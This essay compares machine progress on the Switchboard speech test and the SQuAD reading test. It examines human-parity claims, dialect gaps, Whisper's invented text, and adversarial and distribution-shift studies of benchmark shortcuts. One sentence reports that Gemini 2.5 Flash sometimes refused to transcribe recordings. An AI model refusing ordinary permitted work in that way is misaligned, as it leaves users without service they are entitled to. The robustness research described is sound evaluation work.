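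The choice of baseline makes an even bigger difference for speech. Microsoft's first deep network on this task had an error rate of 16.1 per cent. If the line starts from Cambridge's 19.3 per cent, the network is at −0.76, so machines had covered only a quarter of the distance by 2011. If it starts from the 70 per cent of the early 1990s, the same network is at −0.16, and machines had covered 84 per cent. The first chart would show a long near-stagnation and then a sudden rise, while the second would show most of the progress happening before deep learning.

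### Comparing rates of improvement

Comparing how quickly errors fell avoids some of these problems. Proportional change is the more useful measure here, because going from 10 errors to 5 removes half of them, while going from 50 to 45 removes only a tenth. If errors fall from E₁ to E₂ over T years at a steady proportional rate, the time they take to halve is:

T × ln 2 / ln(E₁ / E₂)

On Switchboard, the error rate fell from roughly 70 per cent to 5.9 per cent in about 23 years, halving about every 6.4 years. For SQuAD, the points missing from a perfect F1 score can be treated as errors. They fell from 49.0 to 8.8, the human level, in 27 months, halving about every 11 months. By this measure, reading comprehension improved about seven times as fast as speech recognition.

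The result varies a lot with the period chosen:

| Test and period | Errors or missing points | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, early 1990s to 2016 | 70 to 5.9 | 6.4 years |
| Switchboard, NIST 2000 test only, 2000 to 2016 | 19.3 to 5.9 | 9.7 years |
| Switchboard, NIST 2000 test only, 2011 to 2016 | 16.1 to 5.9 | 3.5 years |
| SQuAD F1, June 2016 to September 2018 | 49.0 to 8.8 | 11 months |
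| SQuAD F1, November 2016 to September 2018 | 19.6 to 8.8 | 20 months |

Speech recognition improved much faster once it used deep networks. From 2011, its errors halved every three and a half years, and errors on SQuAD fell only about four times as fast overall. SQuAD's faster rate came largely from its first five months, when neural networks replaced the original baseline program. After that, reading comprehension improved about twice as fast as speech recognition had since 2011.

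These figures are only illustrative. Researchers measured the 70 per cent error rate before the NIST test existed, so they used different calls. The 16.1 per cent figure came from a deliberately simple system and the 2016 result from a large combination of networks, so the later progress in speech looks a little faster than it was.

F1 also takes points off some correct answers, so it is not an error rate. A system that answers "in 1996" instead of "1996" loses a third of a point on that question. Halving the missing points on SQuAD may therefore be easier or harder than halving the wrong words in a transcript, and the formula doesn't show which.

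### Methods and hardware that already existed

The best-supported explanation for the remaining difference is that the methods for solving SQuAD were mostly ready when it came out. Kiela and colleagues credit recent progress on language tests to computing power, attention, Transformers and pretrained models, and consider shared benchmarks equally important. Interactive AI Magazine, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, credits progress in speech recognition to intensive research, better algorithms, more data and better hardware. Both fields needed much the same things, but more of them were already available when work on SQuAD began.

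The papers on attention that Kiela and colleagues cite date from 2014 and 2015, before SQuAD came out in 2016. Teams could therefore adapt attention, which already worked on other language tasks, and one team reached an F1 of 70.695 within about ten weeks.

The starting baseline, by contrast, used logistic regression, an older technique that researchers had tried on Deep Read's questions in 2000. Rajpurkar and colleagues' version was far more elaborate but used the same basic technique. The first few months of SQuAD's line on the chart therefore show newer methods overtaking one that researchers had applied to reading sixteen years earlier. On Switchboard, the equivalent change took from 2000 to 2011, because researchers still had to work out how to train deep networks for speech after the fifteen-year span had begun.

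Hardware had also improved. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* describes Moore's law as a doubling of the computation available at a given cost every 12 to 18 months. This rough rule gives 11 to 16 doublings between March 2000, when NIST ran its test, and June 2016, when SQuAD came out, so the same money would have bought about 1,800 to 78,000 times as much computation. Speech researchers got this increase gradually over the span, while the teams working on SQuAD had it from the first day.

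### The training set

SQuAD also came with roughly 86,000 questions for training, and there is some direct evidence that this mattered. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a project at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tracked results on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple reasoning question about short artificial texts. Systems had solved bAbI when they could train on 10,000 examples of each kind, but not when they had only 1,000. The questions were equally hard in both cases, so the number of examples made the difference.

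Even the smaller bAbI training set had 20,000 examples in total, far more than Deep Read's 600 questions or MCTest's 2,640. Rajpurkar and colleagues made SQuAD large enough to train modern systems, so they were building a test for existing methods. Texas Instruments, by contrast, recorded the Switchboard calls about twenty years before deep networks could make good use of them.

SQuAD's training set helps explain why machines progressed faster on it than on earlier reading tests. It explains the gap with speech recognition less well, because Switchboard researchers also had hundreds of hours of transcribed calls. Microsoft's 2011 network cut errors by about a third without extra training data, so speech recognition evidently needed better methods to make full use of the data it had.

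A large dataset also needed careful questions. The CNN/Daily Mail test was much larger than SQuAD, but a 2016 study cited by Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that it required less reasoning than previously thought and that systems had almost reached the highest score possible. A large training set can shorten the time AI takes to match human scores, partly by making the test easier to learn.

### Pretraining and leaderboards

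Pretraining explains only a small part of SQuAD 1.1's short span. Adding ELMo raised the Allen Institute's F1 score by 4.8 points, about an eighth of the original gap between machines and people. BERT came out nine days after machines passed the human F1 score. Pretraining explains the results on SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE much better, since the first systems to pass the human scores there were built on BERT.

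Open leaderboards may have helped by drawing in more teams. Stanford's page lists eleven systems from six groups in 2016 and dozens more in 2017. A team could see the best score, read the paper behind it and submit an improvement within weeks.

But speech researchers had worked with common tests and public scores for decades. According to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021), Charles Wayne, who ran DARPA's speech programme, had NIST create shared datasets and judged the programme by results on them. The first prototype of one such dataset, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. The researcher Kenneth Ward Church, quoted in the textbook, recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

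Fast feedback therefore already existed before 2016. SQuAD was probably easier to enter, since a team needed only text and a fairly modest network, while the best speech systems combined many large networks. That could have increased the number of competitors, but none of these sources measures the effect.

### An easier format

SQuAD's format also favoured quick progress. The system starts with text whose words are already separated and spelled, and the answer is part of that text. A speech recognition system has to work out every word from the sound, including mumbled words.

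Some SQuAD questions were particularly easy. When the answer was a date, even the baseline program had an F1 of 72.1, compared with 93.9 for people. A passage usually contains only a few dates, so there are few wrong answers to choose from. When the answer was a verb phrase, the program scored 31.2 and people scored 82.4. Dates and other numbers made up about a fifth of the answers, and verb phrases only 5.5 per cent.

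The methods available at the time seem to explain the short span better than format does, though difficulty clearly has some effect. If format were the main reason, harder formats should have lasted longer. SQuAD 2.0 was harder than SQuAD 1.1, yet machines passed it in about a third of the time they took on SQuAD 1.1's F1, with much help from BERT. SuperGLUE, however, was harder than GLUE and lasted almost six months longer.

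### Geoffrey Pullum's forecast

The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had expected speech recognition to take forty or fifty years, and he had expected machines to master written language long before speech. In his October 2016 comment on Language Log, he recalled thinking in the 1980s that computers would understand typed sentences well enough for a usable product within a decade. "I was wrong," he wrote. Engineers had learned to transcribe speech with statistics and huge amounts of data, without analysing grammar at all.

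Like Pullum, other researchers had assumed that transcription would depend on understanding language. In 1971, a study group chaired by the computer scientist Allen Newell recommended that speech systems use six levels of knowledge, from the raw sound up to the meaning of sentences. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, people at the time thought that using the higher levels might require significant breakthroughs in artificial intelligence. Raj Reddy, who co-wrote that article, was more optimistic. In 1976, he predicted that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years, which turned out to be too soon.

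Pullum's estimate for speech was perhaps a decade or two too long, which is not bad for a forecast of that length. He made a bigger mistake by getting the order wrong. When he wrote his comment, the best F1 score on the SQuAD leaderboard was 70.956, about twenty points below the human score.

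## What a human-level score on Switchboard leaves out

Microsoft's 2016 system and its professional transcribers made almost the same number of errors on Switchboard. But word error rate counts every error equally, so transcripts with the same score can differ a great deal. The essay *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, written soon after Microsoft's announcement, gives the example "let's meet up Tuesday". Dropping "up" and writing "today" for "Tuesday" each count as one error, but only the second would make someone arrive on the wrong day.

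### The errors behind equal scores

Stolcke and Droppo compared the system's errors with the transcribers' and found them surprisingly similar. Both mostly got short words wrong, such as "a", "is" and "and", and both had trouble with the same speakers. The correlation between machine and human error rates for individual speakers was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would be a perfect match. The CallHome correlation rises to 0.80 when two people who spoke only briefly on someone else's line are left out. The system assumed one speaker per line, and its error rates for these two were 37.5 and 64.7 per cent.

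The one clear difference was that the system more often mistook a hesitation ("uh") for an acknowledgement ("uh-huh"). It did so 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the transcribers did so 4 and 5 times.

Stolcke and Droppo also ran an informal test at a 2017 conference in New Orleans. They showed attendees the reference transcript of an utterance next to the human and machine versions, and asked which was the human version. The attendees got it right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53 per cent, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most had some background in speech processing, and the researchers had told them about the "uh-huh" clue. But they saw one utterance at a time, without the sound, so they had little chance of noticing a pattern that only shows up over many utterances.

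In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021), linguists and engineers at the University of Washington reanalysed the same transcripts and found such a pattern. Because "a" and "and" may top both lists of errors simply by being common, they corrected for how often each class of word occurs. People tended to leave words out, while the system tended to write the wrong word. The system omitted 31 per cent fewer words than the transcribers on Switchboard and 49 per cent fewer on CallHome.

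The differences were largest in the family calls, where the transcribers missed over 13 per cent of conversational words such as "um" and "uh-huh". The system caught more of these, but it was 80 per cent more likely than people to get a content word wrong and about three times as likely to insert one. For example, it turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise". Content words carry most of the meaning, so a reader who only wants to know what the callers said might well prefer the human transcript, even though it leaves out more of the conversational words.

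Mansfield and colleagues concluded instead that a machine working from a transcript may have to transcribe better than people to converse as well as they do. Listeners use words like "um" to follow a conversation and to know when to speak, even if they would not write them down, but the machine has only the words in the transcript.

Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model from OpenAI, shows the same pattern as Microsoft's system. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* reports a test of Arabic speech in noise in which sighted listeners omitted 19 per cent of words and replaced 12 per cent, while Whisper omitted 7 per cent and replaced 18 per cent.

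### Familiar voices and unfamiliar conversations

Some of the Switchboard test speakers have as many as eight conversations in the training data, and Saon and colleagues warned that IBM's models were very good at memorising speech patterns from their training data. But the four test speakers who were new to Microsoft's system were harder for both the system and the human transcribers, and the system's average error rate for them was within the normal spread for the other 36. So there is no sign that familiar voices gave the system a large advantage.

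IBM's results give better evidence that unfamiliar kinds of conversation are a problem. Only 15 of the 1,975 hours of speech used to train its system came from CallHome. Researchers call a mismatch between training and test data like this one a distribution shift. The best transcriber's error rate was 1.7 percentage points higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the system's was 4.8 points higher. A later IBM system matched the transcriber on CallHome in 2021, but most speech differs from Switchboard in more ways than CallHome does. The Switchboard callers were native speakers of American English, and there was little background noise.

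In the years after Microsoft's announcement, commercial services did much worse on other speech. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, collected error rates of 14 to 18 per cent on podcasts with native speakers and averages of 32 to 59 per cent for non-native speakers.

### Leaderboards in 2026

Today's systems are much better and far less specialised. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public comparison that covered 86 systems and 12 datasets by 27 March 2026. The best system's average error rate was 5.42 per cent on short English recordings, which range from audiobooks to company meetings. The lowest averages were 7.32 per cent on long English recordings and 2.67 per cent across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

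These averages cannot be compared with the human scores on Switchboard, because the recordings differ and the scoring ignores fillers. Srivastav and colleagues also cannot fully rule out that some developers trained on the test recordings. They use several datasets for each ranking partly so that a suspiciously good score on one would stand out.

Six of the ten best systems on short English recordings use a large language model, pretrained on general text, to write the transcript. One of them, Microsoft's general-purpose Phi-4 Multimodal, had an average error rate of 6.02 per cent. General models can also fail in ways that older speech recognisers did not. According to *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to transcribe a recording and sometimes added unrequested descriptions of sounds.

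*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) found that four leading speech recognition systems with similar average scores differed greatly under the harder conditions of accented, noisy, impaired and spontaneous speech.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team from a dictation company, tested eleven live transcription systems in October and November 2026. On English dictation in a quiet room, Zoom's system had an error rate of 7.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3 per cent. When the same reader whispered, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7 per cent and OpenAI's to 8.8 per cent.

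The result came from only 16 whispered clips, but it also held in separate recordings of 107 people reading the same passage aloud and in a whisper. Zoom's error rate rose from 0.9 per cent for normal reading to 25.0 per cent for whispering, mostly because it left out words, while OpenAI's rose from 1.3 to 2.1 per cent. The best systems can therefore transcribe whispers almost as well as ordinary speech, at least when the text is well known, but readers cannot identify those systems from scores on ordinary speech.

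### Accents and dialects

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from Koenecke and colleagues, who in 2020 tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers, according to the abstract quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) reports that the recordings came from 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so Koenecke's team attributed it to how the systems processed sound rather than to differences in vocabulary or grammar.

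Race alone does not explain the gap, and regional pronunciation probably matters a great deal. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) cites a finding that Black Americans from Rochester had error rates comparable to those of white Americans. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) links errors to particular features of pronunciation. For example, some speakers pronounce "pen" like "pin", and a system may then write "pin".

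In 2022, Scott and colleagues tested speech recognition on word lists read by people from the Pacific Northwest. Averaged over four commercial systems, the error rate was 20 per cent for African American speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers. However, each group had only four speakers, and IBM's system had an error rate of 21 per cent for both.

Newer models make fewer errors, but the gap between Black and white speakers remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on Americans reading sentences from the same set. Every model had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, also had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but that rate was 8.5 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for white speakers.

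Background noise does not seem to cause the differences between ethnic groups. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports 34 tests on the same collection of recordings, and the differences remained in all 34 after a correction for noise. The correction did not cover echo or distortion, so recording quality could still contribute.

Ginjala and colleagues also compared accents, using a different collection, and found that Indian and African accents were the hardest for every model. The largest version of Whisper had an error rate of 19.0 per cent on Indian-accented English, compared with 17.6 per cent for a version about a sixth of its size.

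None of these figures comes with a human error rate for the same recordings. They show that the systems work less well for some speakers than for others, but not whether people would do better. Someone who grew up with a dialect would probably transcribe it easily, while a professional transcriber from elsewhere might struggle.

### Direct comparisons with people

Machines are now clearly better than people at recognising some noisy English speech. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) mixed recordings of people reading English sentences with background noise, which at its worst was slightly louder than the speech. Twenty listeners, who could pause and replay the audio, got 85.6 per cent of the words right. Nvidia's Parakeet got 95.0 per cent and a version of Whisper got 94.1 per cent. Two older models got 58.2 and 70.2 per cent, so the machines' lead is fairly new.

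The 20 listeners came from diverse backgrounds, and some may not have been native speakers. But in an earlier study, *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024), Whisper also beat native British listeners in most conditions. These listeners heard sentences in static or pub noise, some spoken through a cotton face mask. Whisper's largest version tied with them in pub noise and beat them in every other condition, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a University of Zurich summary. That version had trained on the equivalent of more than 500 years of continuous speech.

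The averages in the 2026 study understate Whisper's worst failures. Whisper sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and in one case made more than 21 errors for every word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues counted any such transcript as zero per cent correct, because a few of them would otherwise have dominated the average.

People still did better than Whisper on American religious radio. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, 2026) checked Whisper against human transcripts of 599 clips, 100 of which a second person also transcribed. Whisper's error rate was 5.14 per cent, while the two people's transcripts differed by 2.57 per cent. Whisper did best on scripted drama and sermons and much worse on listeners' calls, at 7.55 per cent. The paper called the gap between Whisper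 and people modest, although Whisper's error rate was twice as high. A newer system might well narrow the gap, because the version of Whisper tested has an average error rate of 7.83 per cent on the Open ASR Leaderboard, well behind the leaders.

People also did significantly better than Google's speech recogniser at every level of signal damage in experiments with digital voice links, described in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025).

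Machines also do poorly when several people speak at once. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), nine volunteers repeated a target speaker's sentence correctly 92 per cent of the time in clips where the position of the voices varied. A modern speech recogniser produced mostly unintelligible text when voices overlapped, often mixing parts of both speakers' sentences. It also had error rates above 80 per cent in heavy noise, but Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of only 7.4 per cent in Ginjala and colleagues' test with noise as loud as the speech, so not all recognisers do this badly in noise.

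The result for overlapping voices is easier to believe, because current systems also do badly on meetings. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports that seven systems had error rates of 30 to 39 per cent on the cleaner meeting recordings and 36 to 50 per cent on noisy ones. Most of the errors were missing words. Switchboard avoids much of the problem of overlapping voices by recording each caller separately.

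Familiarity with the speaker can matter more than general skill at recognizing speech. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a system adapted to one Czech speaker whom strangers could not understand. The system did better than three of the speaker's four assistants, but the fourth made significantly fewer errors than the system.

| Speech | People's errors | Machine's errors | Ahead |
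|---|---|---|---|
| English sentences in noise (de Oliveira and colleagues) | 14.4% | 5.0% (Parakeet) | Machine |
| Sentences in pub noise (Patman and Chodroff) | About equal | About equal | Neither |
| American religious radio (Bestvater and colleagues) | 2.6% | 5.1% (Whisper) | People |
| One Czech speaker with impaired speech | 42.3% (best assistant) | 56.5% (adapted system) | Best assistant |

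The figures for the Czech speaker count wrong letters instead of wrong words.

Speech recorded by a distant microphone is still very hard for machines to transcribe when other people are talking nearby. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems on audiobook sentences played in a room and recorded from a distance, with several other voices in the background. Error rates ranged from 38.7 to 94.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips. There is no human score for these clips, so the size of any human lead is unknown.

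### Languages with little data

English has far more recorded and transcribed speech than most languages. For Bambara, which is spoken mainly in Mali, every version of Whisper had an error rate above 100 per cent, according to *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026). Existing models that local groups had adapted to Bambara did far better, as did Meta models trained on very little Bambara speech. The main obstacle therefore seems to be a lack of data, and even a small amount helps a lot.

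Dialects of a major language can be just as difficult. Mansoor and colleagues' eleven systems had error rates of 48.8 to 61.8 per cent on Emirati Arabic. Some of these errors may be differences in spelling, because Arabic dialects have no standard written form. Each language set had only 20 clips, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Many people also switch between languages. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in English and another language and set the systems to English only. Gemini, Deepgram and Whisper lost the other language in 86 to 99 per cent of recordings, while OpenAI's two live services and Meta's lost it in at most 20 per cent. In ordinary conversation, people switch more smoothly than in these joined clips, often in the middle of a sentence, so the rates there could be quite different.

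### Invented text

Listeners who cannot make out a whole sentence usually write down the fragments they caught. Whisper was more likely to fill the gaps with wrong information, according to the University of Zurich (UZH). Researchers call such invented text hallucination. Whisper chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written, so it can produce plausible sentences even when the audio is unclear.

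In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues found invented content in about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts, and roughly 38 per cent of those cases included potentially harmful or misleading statements. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites these figures, along with a test in which Whisper's largest version produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech.

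Invented text also explains why that version did so badly on Indian accents. In Ginjala and colleagues' test, extra words made up half of its errors. Most came from repeated phrases or harmless-looking additions, but about 9 per cent changed the meaning. One speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper transcribed this as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A reader without the recording would have no reason to doubt Whisper's sentence.

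The five models in that test that use a large language model added far fewer words on Indian-accented speech than Whisper did, under 3.1 per cent compared with 9.6, but they have not eliminated the problem. *HALAS* (2026), which collects invented text that people identified in the output of modern systems, reports it in 21.4 to 43.8 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model. These rates apply to that collection's own audio, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday use.

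Models seem more likely to invent text when they transcribe casual conversation. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports tests of two language models that accept audio, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. They rarely invented text when transcribing speeches in the European Parliament, but did so in up to 20 per cent of cases on CallHome recordings.

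## What a human-level score on a reading test leaves out

The SQuAD 1.1 test has 9,533 questions on only 46 Wikipedia articles, and teams competed on it for years. A high score could come from reading well, from fitting those particular questions, or from learning the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote them. To find out which, researchers have changed the passages, added misleading sentences and asked people to write questions that machines get wrong.

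### SQuAD on new text

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made four new tests by repeating the process that had produced SQuAD. They used the original code where they could, gave workers the same instructions and paid them the same amount, adjusted for inflation. One test used other Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000, with text from around June 2016. The other three used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each test has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

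They then ran over 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions, exactly as submitted. For a human comparison, the graduate students and postdocs on the team practised on 500 SQuAD training questions, then answered about 1,000 questions from each test. Their F1 on the original questions was 95.1, about four points above the leaderboard's human baseline.

| Source of the new passages | Average fall in F1, all systems | Fall, BERT | Fall, the researchers |
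|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

A system's score could fall for two main reasons. Its designers may have overfitted to the old test, because they kept whatever raised their score and some of those changes worked only on those questions. Or the system may cope badly with distribution shift, in this case a different kind of text. Miller and colleagues separate these by splitting the fall into three parts:

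old test − new test = (old test − all old text) + (all old text − all new text) + (all new text − new test)

"Old test" and "new test" are the system's scores on the two tests. "All old text" and "all new text" are the scores it would get on an unlimited number of questions about each kind of text. The first bracket measures overfitting and the second measures distribution shift. The third is the effect of chance in which questions the new test includes, about 0.6 points either way on the new Wikipedia test.

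The new Wikipedia passages are the same kind of text as the old ones, so the second bracket should be close to zero. Overfitting can therefore explain at most about 1.5 points, the average fall. Even that is probably too much, because the researchers' own scores fell by 2.7 points, which suggests that the new questions were slightly harder. The first bracket does not depend on the new test, so it is just as small for Amazon reviews. About 16 of the 17.4 points lost there must come from the change of text.

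Scores on the two Wikipedia tests also rise together in an almost straight line, and the ranking of systems barely changes. Overfitting would have hurt the newest systems most, shrinking their gains on the new passages, because their designers had the most past results to learn from.

XLNet, a pretrained model released after BERT, tied with the researchers on SQuAD at 95.1. On Amazon reviews it scored 81.7 to their 92.1, a ten-point gap that the SQuAD scores alone did not show.

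Progress on SQuAD still carried over to other text. BiDAF, an attention-based reader from 2016, lost 21.0 points on Amazon reviews, much more than BERT did. Across all the systems, scores on Amazon reviews rose by about 1.36 points for each extra point on SQuAD, so the gap narrowed as systems improved.

It is unclear why reviews and Reddit posts are so much harder for machines. Questions about them more often require everyday knowledge to match different wordings (19 to 20 per cent of questions, compared with 8 per cent on SQuAD), but Miller and colleagues found that such differences explained almost none of the fall in scores. More varied training helped some systems. Delphi, which was trained on six sets of questions, beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit and Amazon but still scored lower than the researchers.

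*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other sets of questions, which ranged from trivia to medical articles. Size and design made little difference to how well a model handled new text, but fine-tuning made a large difference. Scores on the other sets dropped more for models fine-tuned on SQuAD than for models given only a few examples or none.

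The best fine-tuned model beat the best model given a few examples by over ten points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. The gap seems to reflect skill specific to SQuAD, perhaps including knowing how long an answer its crowdworkers preferred. Every system that passed the human score on SQuAD had trained on its questions, so some of what they learned was probably also specific to it.

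### One misleading sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage and changed nothing else. The added sentence resembles the question but does not answer it.

A program writes the first draft. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaces names with similar names and some words with their opposites, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then takes a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, here "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers separately correct the grammar, which gives up to five versions. Three more workers throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with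 the true answer.

In one case, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage names John Elway. The added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A version of BiDAF that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean", although the added sentence gives the wrong number and the wrong game and doesn't mention age.

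Jia and Liang tested sixteen systems. For each question, they kept whichever version of the added sentence lowered the score most, and the systems' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but this overstates human error, because people given five chances to make a mistake will sometimes make one. When the researchers picked one version at random, people scored 89.2, only 3.4 points below their original score, while the systems averaged 46.6, a fall of almost 29 points.

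The four systems studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6 per cent of their errors, compared with 27.3 per cent for people. The systems apparently picked a phrase of the right type near words from the question.

Training BiDAF on passages with an added misleading sentence raised its F1 on such passages from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the sentence from the end of the passage to the start and changed the list of fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers used in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

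The best system on the leaderboard at the time had an F1 of 84.7, below the human score, so these results don't cover the systems that later passed it.

### Right answers without the premise

A shortcut is a pattern that leads to the right answer on a test without the skill the test is meant to measure. Some of the clearest examples come from language inference tasks like GLUE's MNLI, in which a system judges whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For each premise, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

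*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, an older dataset made in the same way. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. It supports the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." It leaves open a third hypothesis, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family.

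Someone could guess all three labels from the hypothesis alone. Workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a word like "not" or "nobody". When writing a hypothesis that the premise left open, they tended to add a reason, and when writing one that it supported, they tended to use vaguer wording. Many SNLI premises described images of dogs, so the word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how far such clues go by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0 per cent of SNLI items and 53.9 per cent of items in MNLI's main test. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35 per cent. They then found that the best of three full systems correctly labelled 87.6 per cent of the MNLI items the classifier had solved and 64.1 per cent of those it had not.

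The split shows that much of the full systems' success came from items that could be answered without comparing the two sentences. It does not prove that the systems ignored the premise, because items with an obvious clue may also be easier to reason about.

Shortcuts still help the models of 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from inference items and gave what was left to eight language models. The contradiction about the bamboo sticks would shrink to "A is not taking for any of her", which makes little sense but still contains the clue "not". The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 70 per cent of their lead over guessing on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, which was designed to have fewer such clues.

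But the models also got between 93 and 98 per cent right when the researchers gave all eight of them the full text of 148 new items that avoided the best-known clues. A high MNLI score can therefore come from real inference or from good guessing, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### Questions written to defeat a machine

Nie, Williams and colleagues introduced ANLI in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). They gave each crowdworker a passage and a label, and asked for a hypothesis that would make a model choose the wrong label. The worker saw the model's response at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model.

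One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. It follows that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model classified this hypothesis as undetermined by the passage. An expert who labelled 500 items from each round found that 58 per cent required outside facts or reasoning, such as the fact that Rwanda has no coast.

ANLI was collected in three rounds, the first against BERT and the others against stronger RoBERTa models. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 91.0 on MNLI but 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 on the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing would score 33. A version given only the hypotheses scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8, so the passage hardly helped the full model in the last two rounds. ANLI's test items had to pass a human check, so people should do well on them almost by design.

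Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied the same idea to SQuAD. Workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages to try to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa, and a question succeeded if the model's answer scored an F1 of 40 per cent or less. The researchers collected 12,000 questions for each model. They used one checker's answer to each question to measure non-expert human performance.

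| Model the questions had to defeat | People, F1 | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD only | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and all three new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 78.5 | 64.3 | 74.1 |
| BERT | 76.9 | 43.5 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa | 73.7 | 26.7 | 52.7 |

RoBERTa trained only on SQuAD had an F1 of 86.3 on ordinary SQuAD questions. People did far better than RoBERTa on questions written to fool it, although they also found these the hardest.

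### Do hostile questions represent ordinary reading?

These tests make machines look worse than they would in everyday use. In ANLI's second and third rounds, people wrote hypotheses meant to fool RoBERTa, yet it disagreed with the writer on only about 17 per cent of them, and checkers confirmed about half of those as real mistakes. The test items come only from these confirmed mistakes. A test made up only of questions that one person had already got wrong would also understate how well people read.

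Some of the questions' difficulty is even specific to one trained copy of a model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training, and its F1 on the questions written against the original copy rose from 5.3 to 29.4. The researchers also dropped every test question that none of three checkers could answer as the writer had, which removed 12 to 17 per cent of the questions and helped raise the human scores.

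Questions written to defeat strong models also differ from ordinary ones. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, its F1 score on SQuAD was 82.8. The score was 80.0 when they trained it on the same number of questions written to defeat BiDAF, and 72.1 when the questions were written to defeat RoBERTa itself. They also warned that such tests go out of date. In the same paper, RoBERTa was already only about four points behind people on the questions that had defeated BiDAF.

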